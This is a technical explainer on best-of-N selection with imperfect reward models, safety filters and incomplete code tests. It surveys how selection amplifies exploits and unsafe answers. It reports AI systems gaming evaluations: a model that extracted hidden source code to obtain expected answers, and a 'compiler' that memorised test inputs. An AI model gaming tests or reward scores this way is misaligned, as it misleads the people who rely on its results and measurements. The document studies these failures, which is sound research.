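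These falls happened within 512 candidates, whereas the peaks in the gold-model experiments often lie beyond the number anyone would draw for a single question. A developer who draws 16 answers with a proxy for which α/β = 5 gets 79% of the possible gain and stays far below the peak at 1,400. Cobbe and colleagues ranked 100 solutions, also well short of the 400 at which their accuracy began to fall. The BigBench-Hard result shows that such a margin does not carry over from one task to another. With the same reward model, accuracy fell by a tenth on school mathematics and by nine tenths on BigBench-Hard.

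## Answers filtered for safety and then ranked by reward

The experiments above used a single score to select answers. A developer who worries about harmful answers can add a second model that judges only safety. The system then draws N answers, drops those that the safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. *LaMDA* (2022) describes the same approach in Google's dialogue model LaMDA, which dropped candidate responses whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, ranked the others for quality, and returned the top one.

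Such a system relies on two proxies, and either can be wrong. In an August 2026 preprint, Wachi and colleagues separate the effects of the two errors. They use "safety hacking" for cases where the returned answer passed the filter but is unsafe. If no answer passes, the system returns nothing, which doesn't count as safety hacking. A *survivor* is an answer that passes the filter. *Contamination* is the presence of unsafe answers among the survivors, and the filter alone determines it. *Amplification* is how much more often the ranking returns an unsafe survivor than a random choice among the survivors would.

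A filter treats all answers that pass it alike, so one that barely passed is ranked by reward alone, just like one that is obviously harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead subtracts a weighted safety penalty from the reward, with the weight set using a small calibration set, and ranks by the result. A doubtful answer then needs a higher reward to win. This helps with answers that the safety model scores as doubtful, but an unsafe answer that it scores as harmless has an advantage under both methods.

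### What an accurate filter guarantees

Suppose the safety model scores each answer between 0 for unsafe and 1 for safe, and the filter keeps answers that score at least b. An unsafe survivor should have scored 0 and scored b or more, so its squared error is at least b². Averaging over all answers gives a limit on contamination:

$$\text{unsafe share of survivors}\le\frac{\text{average squared error}}{b^2\times\text{share of answers that pass}}$$

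With b = 0.95, a typical error of 0.1 and 83% of answers passing the filter, at most 1.3% of the passing answers are unsafe. A safety model that is accurate on average therefore guarantees that only a small share of passing answers are unsafe, and a developer who returned a random passing answer could rely on that guarantee.

It doesn't carry over to the top-ranked survivor. In the two-output example of Wachi and colleagues, the rare unsafe answer barely passes the filter, so the safety model's typical error is as misleading as the reward model's. If the unsafe answer has probability 0.0001 and b = 0.95, the safety model's typical error is only 0.0095, but with 30,000 draws the winner is unsafe 95% of the time.

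### The race for the highest score

In that example the unsafe answer always outscores the safe one. Usually the scores of safe and unsafe survivors overlap, and the result depends on which group supplies the highest scores. For a cut-off t, let S(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a reward score above t. Let U(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. If no safe survivor scores above t and at least one unsafe survivor does, the winner must be unsafe. The chance of an unsafe winner is therefore at least

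$$(1-S(t))^N-(1-S(t)-U(t))^N$$

The first term is the probability that none of the N draws is a safe survivor above t, and subtracting the second removes the cases in which no unsafe survivor is above t either. The inequality holds for every t, so one can use the t that gives the highest value. Swapping the safe and unsafe groups gives a lower limit on the chance that a safe survivor wins, and subtracting that from 1 gives an upper limit on the chance that an unsafe one wins.

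Both limits depend mainly on the average numbers of safe and unsafe survivors above the cut-off, NS(t) and NU(t). If some cut-off has on average at most 0.05 safe survivors and at least 3 unsafe ones above it, the winner is unsafe at least 90% of the time. If the numbers are reversed, the winner is unsafe at most 10% of the time. Wachi and colleagues suggest estimating these two averages as a practical test. The test requires safety labels only for high-scoring survivors, but those labels have to be better than the filter's.

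Their earlier simulation shows how the balance changes towards the top. Safe survivors outnumbered unsafe ones by 39 to 1, but the reward errors of the unsafe ones had a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.2. (The counts below and the other figures in this section that name no source are fresh arithmetic.)

| Reward score above | Safe survivors per million draws | Unsafe survivors per million draws |
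|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61,900 | 2,120 |
| 1.2 | 8,870 | 1,590 |
| 1.4 | 526 | 1,150 |
| 1.6 | 12 | 808 |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 548 |

Among answers that pass the safety filter, safe ones outnumber unsafe ones by 29 to 1 above a reward of 1.0, but unsafe ones outnumber safe ones by about 5,000 to 1 above 1.8. A set of 8,192 draws contains on average 4.5 unsafe answers that pass the filter and score above 1.8, compared with 0.001 safe ones, so by the formula the chance of an unsafe winner is at least 98.8%. With ten draws, the highest reward is usually lower, in the range where safe answers dominate, and the chance of an unsafe winner is at most 4.8%.

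Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe winner tends to 1 if the reward cut-off can be raised with N so that the expected number of safe survivors above it goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This can happen even without thick-tailed errors. If the errors in both groups have normal upper tails and true rewards stay within a finite range, it is enough for the errors to have a larger standard deviation among unsafe survivors. The largest of N normal errors with standard deviation σ is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the gap between the largest unsafe error and the largest safe error keeps growing with N. Eventually this gap makes up for any fixed difference in true reward and any shortage of unsafe survivors.

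"Eventually" can mean a very large N, though. If unsafe answers in the simulation had errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the theorem would still apply, but the two groups would not have equal chances of winning until tens of trillions of draws. The theorem matters for systems people might build only if the unsafe group's advantage appears at scores that a practical number of draws can reach.

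### Controls in the simulation

In the simulation, the share of returned answers that are unsafe rises from about 14% at N = 100 to 69% at N = 1,000 and nearly 100% at N = 8,192. Wachi and colleagues ran 5,000 trials at each N and counted only trials that returned an answer, because a single draw fails the filter 60% of the time.

When the system instead chose at random among the answers that passed the filter, the unsafe share of its choices stayed near the starting level at every N. More draws let more unsafe answers through, but they let through more safe ones in the same proportion, so the extra draws alone can't explain a rise in the unsafe share.

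When both groups' errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, ranking eliminated unsafe winners by N = 32, because unsafe answers scored lower on average and their errors were no more spread out than those of safe answers. The mean true reward settled at 0.8, the value of a safe answer. At N = 8,192, the share of unsafe winners was 0.697 when the errors on unsafe answers had a standard deviation of 0.6, and 0.9998 when it was 1.2.

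A better filter delays the failure to a larger N. If the filter let through a tenth as many unsafe answers, they would make up 0.1% of draws, and the unsafe share at N = 8,192 would fall from 99.96% to about 54%. At N = 1, the same improvement would cut the unsafe share nearly tenfold.

### Two reward models on the same answers

The simulation shows that amplification can be extreme, but its error sizes are invented. To test real models, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, for each of 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and kept those it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. The first reward model was Beaver, from a group at Peking University. Since true safety can't be observed directly, they used a classifier from the HarmBench project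 as a proxy for it.

With Beaver, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2 and kept the answers, filter decisions and safety labels the same, the share fell instead, to 6.8%.

Unsafe winners fall into two groups. In the first, every answer that passed the safety filter was unsafe, so any ranking would have returned an unsafe answer. In the second, both safe and unsafe answers passed, and an unsafe one received the highest reward.

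| Share of returned answers | N = 1, either reward model | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, with no safe survivor available | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe, after outscoring a safe survivor | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All unsafe answers (rounded separately) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The first row is the same for both reward models because it depends only on the answers and the filter. It falls as N grows, since a larger set of draws is more likely to include a safe survivor. The whole difference between Beaver and Skywork at N = 256 therefore comes from how they rank the same survivors. Because only the reward model changed, this is unusually clean evidence for an experiment with language models.

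The second row is easier to misread. It starts at zero because a single draw has nothing to outscore, and it would rise even under random ranking. The evidence of amplification is the comparison with a random survivor of the filter. Wachi and colleagues report that the unsafe share under Beaver exceeded that baseline by more as N grew. They also had another language model, gpt-5-mini, rate the winners, giving full marks only to answers that were both safe and useful. As N grew, Beaver's reward scores rose and these ratings fell, which is reward over-optimisation with a filter in place.

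The experiment wasn't designed to explain why the two reward models differ so much, but their training suggests a reason. Beaver's reward model comes from the project described in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), in which crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings, and meant the two to work together. In one of their examples, a question about how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness. PKU-Alignment's model card, *Beaver's Reward Model*, also gives helpfulness as the reward model's purpose. A reward model trained this way is likely to score compliance above refusal on a harmful request, so in a filtered system only the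 filter prevents the compliant answer from being selected.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes training Skywork on 26 million preference pairs of many kinds, selected from a larger pool. The paper reports a score of 96.7 on the safety part of the RewardBench v2 test and 82.8 on a best-of-N test of harmlessness. Ranking by Skywork probably works as a second safety check on whatever the filter missed. The two reward models also differ in their underlying language models and in how much data they were trained on, so those differences could be the cause instead.

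The decrease with Skywork shows only that safe answers that passed the filter got most of the top scores up to N = 256. A rarer exploit could still reverse the trend at larger N, as in the earlier models.

### A second filter

Wachi and colleagues repeated the Beaver runs with Google's ShieldGemma as the filter to check whether the pattern was specific to Llama Guard. They used 179 separate prompts to set ShieldGemma's threshold so that it passed about the same share of answers as Llama Guard, 82.4% compared with 83.0%. The unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a smaller increase than before. The standard errors are 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, and both figures come from the same prompts, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether this increase is more than noise.

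At N = 256, when both safe and unsafe answers passed the filter, the top-ranked answer was unsafe 35% of the time. Unsafe answers chosen from such mixed sets made up 13.8% of all returned answers, so only about 39% of the prompts that got an answer had a mixed set (13.8% / 35%). For most of the other prompts, only safe answers passed the filter, so no ranking could have picked an unsafe one. If a random answer that passes the filter is unsafe about 12% of the time overall, as at N = 1, it would be unsafe roughly 28% of the time in the mixed sets. Ranking by Beaver raised that to 35%, far below the near-certainty in the simulation.

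The unsafe rate among returned answers also leaves out a drawback of drawing more candidates. With ShieldGemma, the system returned nothing for 14.2% of single draws but for only 1.3% of prompts at N = 256. Getting an answer more often is better for ordinary requests, but returning nothing is a good outcome for a harmful one, and extra draws give the system more chances to find something that gets past the filter. Over all prompts, including those that got no answer, the unsafe share rose from roughly 10% to nearly 15%.

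### How much the safety labels can support

All of these rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which makes mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared it with the majority judgement of human labellers on 596 answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. These figures and its overall accuracy of 90.1% imply that it flagged about 52 of 326 harmless answers, or 16%. *JailbreakBench* (2024) had earlier found that it agreed with human labels only 78.3% of the time.

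The classifier's false-alarm rate of 16% is higher than the 9.1% of survivors it flagged in the main experiment. It must have raised fewer false alarms there, but a large part of that 9.1% could still be harmless answers, so the starting level is very uncertain.

The direction of the change is more secure, though errors could affect it too. If false alarms were equally common among all survivors, they would add about the same amount at every N and under both reward models. But if the classifier tends to flag detailed answers that discuss a harmful subject without giving real help, and Beaver scores detailed answers higher, some of the rise under Beaver would come from harmless answers with the wrong label. This would be easy to check, because at N = 256 each prompt has one winner per reward model, so there are fewer than 150 flagged winners in all and people could read every one.

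Part of the measured contamination may also reflect different definitions of harm. According to *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard 3 classifies answers by a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons, while ShieldGemma applies four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of the four specifically covers privacy or misinformation. If the HarmBench classifier flags an answer for a harm that the filter wasn't built to detect, a more accurate version of the same filter wouldn't remove that answer. A developer still has to treat it as contamination, because the user receives it.

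All the prompts come from collections designed to draw out harmful behaviour, so 13.4% does not estimate how often a filtered system gives unsafe answers in ordinary use, where most questions have few unsafe answers to find. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also the only generator, and another model might produce a different mix of unsafe answers that pass the filter.

The theorems and experiments assume that the N answers are independent draws, so they do not cover systems that revise an answer in response to its score, or that extend the most promising partial answers and abandon the others. Wachi and colleagues did not test such systems, but think they may amplify the filter's errors more strongly, because they steer the generator towards high scores instead of relying on chance to produce them.

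## Programs accepted because they pass incomplete tests

Developers who select programs with tests filter the candidates without ranking those that pass. A program that is wrong only on inputs the tests omit still passes. This *false pass* is the form an exploit takes when the proxy has only two values, pass and fail.

All programs that pass the tests get the same score, so one that exploits gaps in the tests cannot outscore a correct one, although it could on a graded proxy. More attempts can still do harm, but only if returning a wrong program is worse than returning none.

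### One task at a time

For a single task, let c be the probability that a draw is correct and passes, and e the probability that it is wrong and passes, which is the exploit rate. At least one of N programs passes with probability $1-(1-c-e)^N$. Whichever passing program the developer keeps, it is correct with probability c/(c+e). The result is therefore correct with probability

$$\frac{c}{c+e}\left[1-(1-c-e)^N\right]$$

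Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and a more general one for several generators. For c = 0.2 and e = 0.02 it gives the following. (The worked examples in this section that name no source are fresh arithmetic.)

| | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Wrong program | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| No program passes | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

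The values in the first row never fall as attempts are added, because another attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed the tests, and then the developer has no accepted program for it to replace. The values also never exceed 0.91, the share of passing programs that are correct. Halving e would raise this limit to 0.95, but extra attempts cannot raise it.

A developer can therefore stop at the first candidate that passes the tests. In Iyengar's simulation on competition programming problems, stopping early gave about the same success rate and saved between 5% and 25% of the budget.

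The chance of returning a wrong program is at most Ne, which is only 6% for three attempts in this example. Incomplete tests therefore look almost as good as perfect ones in a trial with few attempts.

Filters also reject some correct programs, which lowers c. In an example from Iyengar, a language model judged a coding agent's repairs to real software. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems, but keeping only the repairs that the judge rated at least 50% likely to be correct cut this to 25.1%. A strict filter was worth using only when the agent had more attempts.

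### When a wrong program costs more than none

Iyengar's success rate counts a wrong program the same as no program. In practice a hidden bug can be worse than an unfinished task, because people may rely on the program before anyone finds the fault. Suppose that a correct program earns 1, a wrong one costs r, and returning nothing is worth 0. The expected net value on one task is then

$$\frac{c-re}{c+e}\left[1-(1-c-e)^N\right]$$

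Each further attempt adds value if c is greater than re, but if c is smaller, even the first attempt loses value on average. The expected value for a single task therefore doesn't peak at an intermediate N.

A peak can appear when the same N applies to tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with c = 0.5 and e = 0, and half are hard, with c = 0 and e = 0.02. Let a wrong program cost as much as a correct one earns, so r = 1. Averaged over all tasks:

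| | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct program | 0.250 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Tasks with a wrong program | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.166 | 0.434 |
| Net value | 0.240 | 0.436 | 0.334 | 0.066 |

Net value peaks at N = 5. By then the generator has solved 97% of the easy tasks, so nearly all further attempts go to hard tasks, where the only programs that pass are wrong. The share of tasks solved would, on its own, show no difference between 20 attempts and 100.

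In general, one more attempt changes net value by the average over tasks of

$$(1-c-e)^N(c-re)$$

The probability that a task still has no passing program after N attempts falls most slowly where passes are rarest. As N grows, the effect of another attempt therefore depends increasingly on those tasks. Net value falls if false passes are common enough on them relative to correct ones.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in answers to mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic check accepted one, and asked human experts to judge a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of the answers to problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that judged the same kind of sample also found more errors after more attempts,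 but far fewer overall, and the stricter model rejected only 24% in the last group.

Developers also train models on accepted answers, and wrongly accepted ones can teach a model bad reasoning. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers selected from 16 attempts, it averaged 20.7 on five mathematics tests. When they trained it on answers selected from two attempts, it averaged 21.7 with only a third as many training pairs. The difference is small, and the answers from 16 attempts could also have done worse because they were less like what the model usually writes.

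### Stricter tests for short Python programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false passes on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks for which other researchers had written much larger test suites. They used the original tests as the proxy and the larger suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the standard for correctness.

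Their generators ranged from small open models such as Vicuna 7B and Code Llama to Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o, which was the most accurate. Most models wrote 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. These models are all old now, so their absolute scores are little guide to how current systems perform.

Stroebl and colleagues inspected ten false passes by hand. One task was to find the positive numbers in a list, but the program also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was correct but too slow for large inputs. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that some task descriptions are ambiguous about unusual inputs, so some false passes may reflect reasonable readings.

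Faults in the larger suites could also have made correct programs look like false passes. To reduce this risk, Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program, from any model, that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. They traced most of these failures to a bug in how the suite compared large numbers. They also dropped 29 MBPP tasks and 14 HumanEval tasks on which some programs passed the larger suite but failed the original tests.

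Most of the false passes came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 remaining HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 remaining MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. A developer could therefore gain a lot by improving the tests for those tasks.

### The best number of attempts

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized false passes. For each number of attempts K up to 200, they returned the first program that passed HumanEval's original tests. That program earned 1 point if it also passed the larger suite and received a fixed penalty if it didn't. They tried penalties from zero to eight times the reward and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the programs.

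The best number of attempts, K, was often below ten, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct program, the best K was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the tasks at all.

They attribute the early peak to the spread of task difficulty. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given language model, so later attempts went mainly to the hard ones. Like the example, their mathematical model has two kinds of task. With their estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves them in 87% of attempts. It solves the other 42% in only 13% of attempts, and a quarter of its wrong programs pass the tests.

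With these values, if a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, net value peaks at 0.47 when K = 2. Unlimited attempts would still give 0.43, so making too many reduces net value only slightly. If a false pass does twice that harm, a single attempt is best, with a net value of 0.34, and unlimited attempts give 0.15. If the harm is less than about 0.6 of the benefit, further attempts are worthwhile even on hard tasks, and net value never falls. Whether to stop early therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does, which Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate for any real use.

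(Their printed formula weights later attempts by the updated shares of easy and hard tasks where it needs the original shares. This exaggerates the later gains and losses but does not change their signs, so it gives the correct best K.)

For Code Llama and the Command models, the best K was much higher when the penalty for a false pass was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this. It may be that weaker models need many attempts even on tasks they can solve, so it takes more attempts before most of the remaining tasks are ones they can't solve. In the example with two kinds of task, lowering c on the easy tasks from 0.5 to 0.05 moves the peak from 5 attempts to 30.

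### Whether a weak model can catch up with a strong one

With perfect tests and enough attempts, a cheap model would eventually match an expensive one on any task the cheap model can solve at all. If the tests are incomplete, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. When an expensive model's first attempt is correct more often than that, the cheap model can't catch up at any N. For example, a model with c = 0.2 and e = 0.02 is limited to about 91% accuracy, so it could never match one whose first attempt is right 92% of the time.

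Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models fell short of GPT-4o's first attempt in this way. On both sets of tasks, programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. The ceilings are uncertain for the weakest models because no program passed for some tasks. Command Light still had many such tasks after 1,000 attempts at each task.

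Stroebl and colleagues also claim more broadly that no amount of repetition lets a weak model match a "sufficiently strong" one. This is true by definition if "sufficiently strong" means more accurate than the weak model's ceiling. In their measurements, the ceiling was low enough to matter for these models and tests. With a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, e would be zero and this obstacle would disappear.

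Iyengar presents an analysis of the same data as a replication, but it measures a different quantity, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests. On HumanEval, that share was only 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes probably involve unusual inputs that the tests omit, so its wrong programs pass more often. But it also makes far fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of its passing programs can still be wrong.

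For example, suppose a weak model is correct in 20% of attempts and 5% of its wrong programs pass. Then e is 0.04 and the ceiling is 83%. If a strong model is correct in 90% of attempts and 30% of its wrong programs pass, e is 0.03 and the ceiling is 97%. Anyone who changes the generator therefore has to measure again how often wrong programs pass.

### Repairs to real software

HumanEval tasks are short, and larger programs have more room for faults that the tests miss. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems in real Python projects, and an agent solves one by writing a change to the code, called a patch, that passes the project's tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to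 fifth place.

One task was to pass a database password to another program, which accepts it only as text. The project's test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a numeric one. Yu and colleagues used language models to write their stricter tests, and then to loosen any that demanded one particular solution. Some of the rejected patches may still have been correct, so 19.8% is an estimate.

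METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in March that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers can reject a working patch for reasons such as poor style, so this doesn't mean that half were wrong. METR also points out that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

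*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared weak and strong models on 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which checked each feature separately, but not hidden tests, which checked the same features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but those using weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden results was also larger for larger programs, although program size explained only about a fifth of its variation.

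Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but an honest attempt with ordinary bugs in how its features interact would also produce a gap. The term does fit some cases, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The agents revised their programs after seeing the visible test results, so the programs were not independent draws. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

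### Tests and judgements from language models

In all of these studies of programs except SWE-ABS, the tests came from the benchmark. A developer with a new task often has no tests and asks a language model to write some. Stroebl and colleagues left this case open, noting that such tests might also reject correct programs.

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models write 64 programs per task and used tests written by the models to select one. Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the selected program was wrong on between 4% and 21% of tasks even though a correct one was among the 64. The largest gap was for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on HumanEval+, where 94% of tasks had a correct program among the 64 but selection picked one for only 73%. That was still better than the model's first attempts, which were correct 65% of the time.

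He and colleagues then added a misleading sentence to the task description without changing what the program had to do. This increased the loss in all 11 combinations, by between 0.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The models wrote fewer tests that contradicted the sentence, so the tests omitted the inputs on which the programs failed. Removing the sentence from only the test-writing instructions reduced the loss, which is good evidence that errors shared between programs and tests caused part of the loss.

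Using several judges has the same limitation. In Iyengar's data, a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the success rate hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 points at N = 64.

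A graded score doesn't reliably avoid the ceiling of a pass/fail check, because its own limit depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are correct. On the mathematics problems, the answer with the highest combined score from many models was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions, it was correct only about 43% of the time, while a single judge was right 46% to 49% of the time.

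### Scores that depend on how cheating counts

False passes also affect estimates of what a model can do. METR (2026) reported such a case in June, when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

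| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row. Even counting the cheating runs as failures depends on METR having detected the cheating.

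These figures differ because of how the runs were scored. Best-of-N selection played no part, since nobody drew many runs and kept the best one. A developer who selected runs by the raw score would accept the cheating runs along with the honest successes, and the frequency of cheating runs would then be part of e.

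## Selection repeated over many rounds

After selecting winners, a developer can train the generator on them, or put them in its prompt as examples to improve on, and then draw new candidates. If some of the winners exploit the score, the generator produces such candidates more often in the next round.

### Programs that find patterns in DNA

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested both single and repeated selection on one task. The language model GLM-4.7 wrote programs to find motifs, short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The proxy was a program's score on 15 synthetic cases. As a stand-in for true utility, Smith then re-scored programs on a benchmark of 53 cases with real genomic sequences. The benchmark score is roughly the chance that a program ranks a sequence the protein binds to above one it doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

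To study a single round, Smith collected two pools of programs from two different prompts. Each program came from an independent attempt with no feedback on earlier ones. For each N, Smith repeatedly drew N programs from a pool, selected the one with the highest proxy score, and averaged the benchmark scores of the selected programs. As N grew, this average rose and then levelled off in the pool of 83 programs, but fell in the pool of 114. Proxy and benchmark scores rose together for most programs, but the program with the highest proxy score in the pool of 114 did badly on the benchmark, and larger samples are more likely to include it.

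The result fits the model of a rare exploit that outscores everything else, but the evidence is thin. The fall comes from a single program, and the 5,000 samples that Smith drew for each N all reuse the same pool, so they add nothing about how common such programs are. One faulty program in 114 is compatible with an exploit rate anywhere between about 0.02% and 5%. If the rate was 1 in 114 under both prompts, a pool of 83 would still have a 48% chance of containing no exploit, so the difference between the curves may be luck. The study is also a preprint by one author, on one task and with one language model. (These percentages, and the other worked figures in this section that name no source, are fresh arithmetic.)

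Repeated selection did more damage than selecting once. Smith let agents revise their programs over many rounds. In one run, the benchmark score rose from 0.816 early on to 0.844 in the middle, then fell to 0.699 at the end, while the proxy score climbed to 1.02. No single-attempt program had scored above about 0.87 on the proxy. Smith also ran several evolutionary searches, which generate new programs from earlier high scorers. The final programs that reached about 1.0 on the proxy scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on the benchmark, lower than the worst single-attempt program (0.62), and one found no motifs in real data. Programs from the middle of such runs typically scored around 0.85 on the benchmark.

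The best benchmark score in the study, 0.882, came from a search whose proxy score peaked at 0.836. Two repeats of the same set-up reached higher proxy scores but lower benchmark scores, 0.805 and 0.702.

### What carries over between rounds

A proxy score can rise through several processes, which Wahi distinguishes by what changes. In *selection-induced concentration*, the generator and scorer stay fixed, and selection increasingly favours the generator's highest-scoring outputs, as in Smith's two pools. In *fixed-evaluator adaptation*, someone repeatedly revises the generator's weights or prompt while the scorer stays the same. In *co-adaptation*, the scorer changes too, usually because someone has noticed an exploit and tried to fix the fault that allowed it.

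A system can adapt without training, because a shared prompt, a stored memory or a tuned setting can carry an exploit from one round to the next while the model's weights stay the same. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt affects every later answer that uses the prompt, not just one. In one incident that Wahi reports, corrupted labels led prompt optimisation to remove correct compliance rules. A developer can, however, read a prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore one of them, whereas the effect of a change in weights is hard to determine by inspection.

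### Four rounds of eight candidates

In a simple idealised form of fixed-evaluator adaptation, the generator draws N candidates for a prompt in each round, and the top scorer wins. The developer then trains the generator until its single draws have the same distribution as the winners. Suppose, as before, that exploits outscore every honest candidate.

If a share h of draws is honest before a round, the winner is honest with probability $h^N$, and this becomes the honest share of single draws in the next round. Selecting again raises it to the power N once more. Starting from an exploit rate of p, the exploit share after T rounds is therefore

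$$1-(1-p)^{N^T}$$

This is the single-round formula with $N^T$ candidates in place of N. The same substitution applies to the whole distribution. A draw falls below the original generator's q-quantile with probability $q^N$ after one round and $q^{N^T}$ after T rounds. Every earlier result about best-of-N from a fixed generator therefore holds after T rounds with this substitution.

For p = 0.001 and N = 8, with honest values uniform between 0 and 1, worthless exploits, and a proxy that scores exploits just above 1:

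| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of candidates in one round | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Exploit share | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40% | 98% |
| Average proxy score | 0.500 | 0.890 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Average true utility | 0.500 | 0.882 | 0.924 | 0.598 | 0.017 |

After two rounds, the proxy score and true utility are both very high. The third round raises the proxy score by 0.013 but lowers true utility by a third, and the fourth removes almost all of what remains. Four rounds take 32 draws per prompt, whereas reaching the same result in one round takes 4,096, so capping the number of candidates per round does little to limit total selection. Even with only two candidates per round, ten rounds bring the exploit share to 64%.

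Making exploits rarer also helps less than it does in a single round. If exploits are a thousand times rarer, a developer using a fixed generator can draw a thousand times as many candidates at the same risk. When selection is repeated with eight candidates per round, the same reduction delays the problem by only about three rounds. Exploits become the majority in round 4 if they start at one in a thousand, in round 7 at one in a million and in round 10 at one in a billion. Nobody could find an exploit that occurs once in a billion draws by inspecting the original generator's output.

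Selecting among answers when the model is used counts as another round. If a developer trains a model through three rounds, then draws eight answers to each question and picks the highest-scoring one, that answer is an exploit 98% of the time, although only 40% of the model's single answers are. Testing single answers would therefore badly understate the failure rate.

The KL divergence from the original generator gives little warning of the jump in exploit share from 6% to 40% and then to 98%. Each round after the first adds about log N, or 2.1 nats for eight candidates, so the divergence grows at a nearly steady rate (1.2, 3.2, 5.2 and 7.3 nats).

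### Training a model on its own winners

Sessa and colleagues train language models in nearly this way. Their iterative method draws a few answers from a reference copy of the model, called the anchor, and trains the model to match the distribution of the best ones. It then moves the anchor towards the trained model and repeats. The reward kept rising throughout training when each round used two or four candidates. When they trained on a single round of 4, 8 or 16 candidates, the reward levelled off, soonest for the smallest N. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that single-round training levels off because one round can make a model only as good as best-of-N from its starting model, so any further gain requires more rounds.

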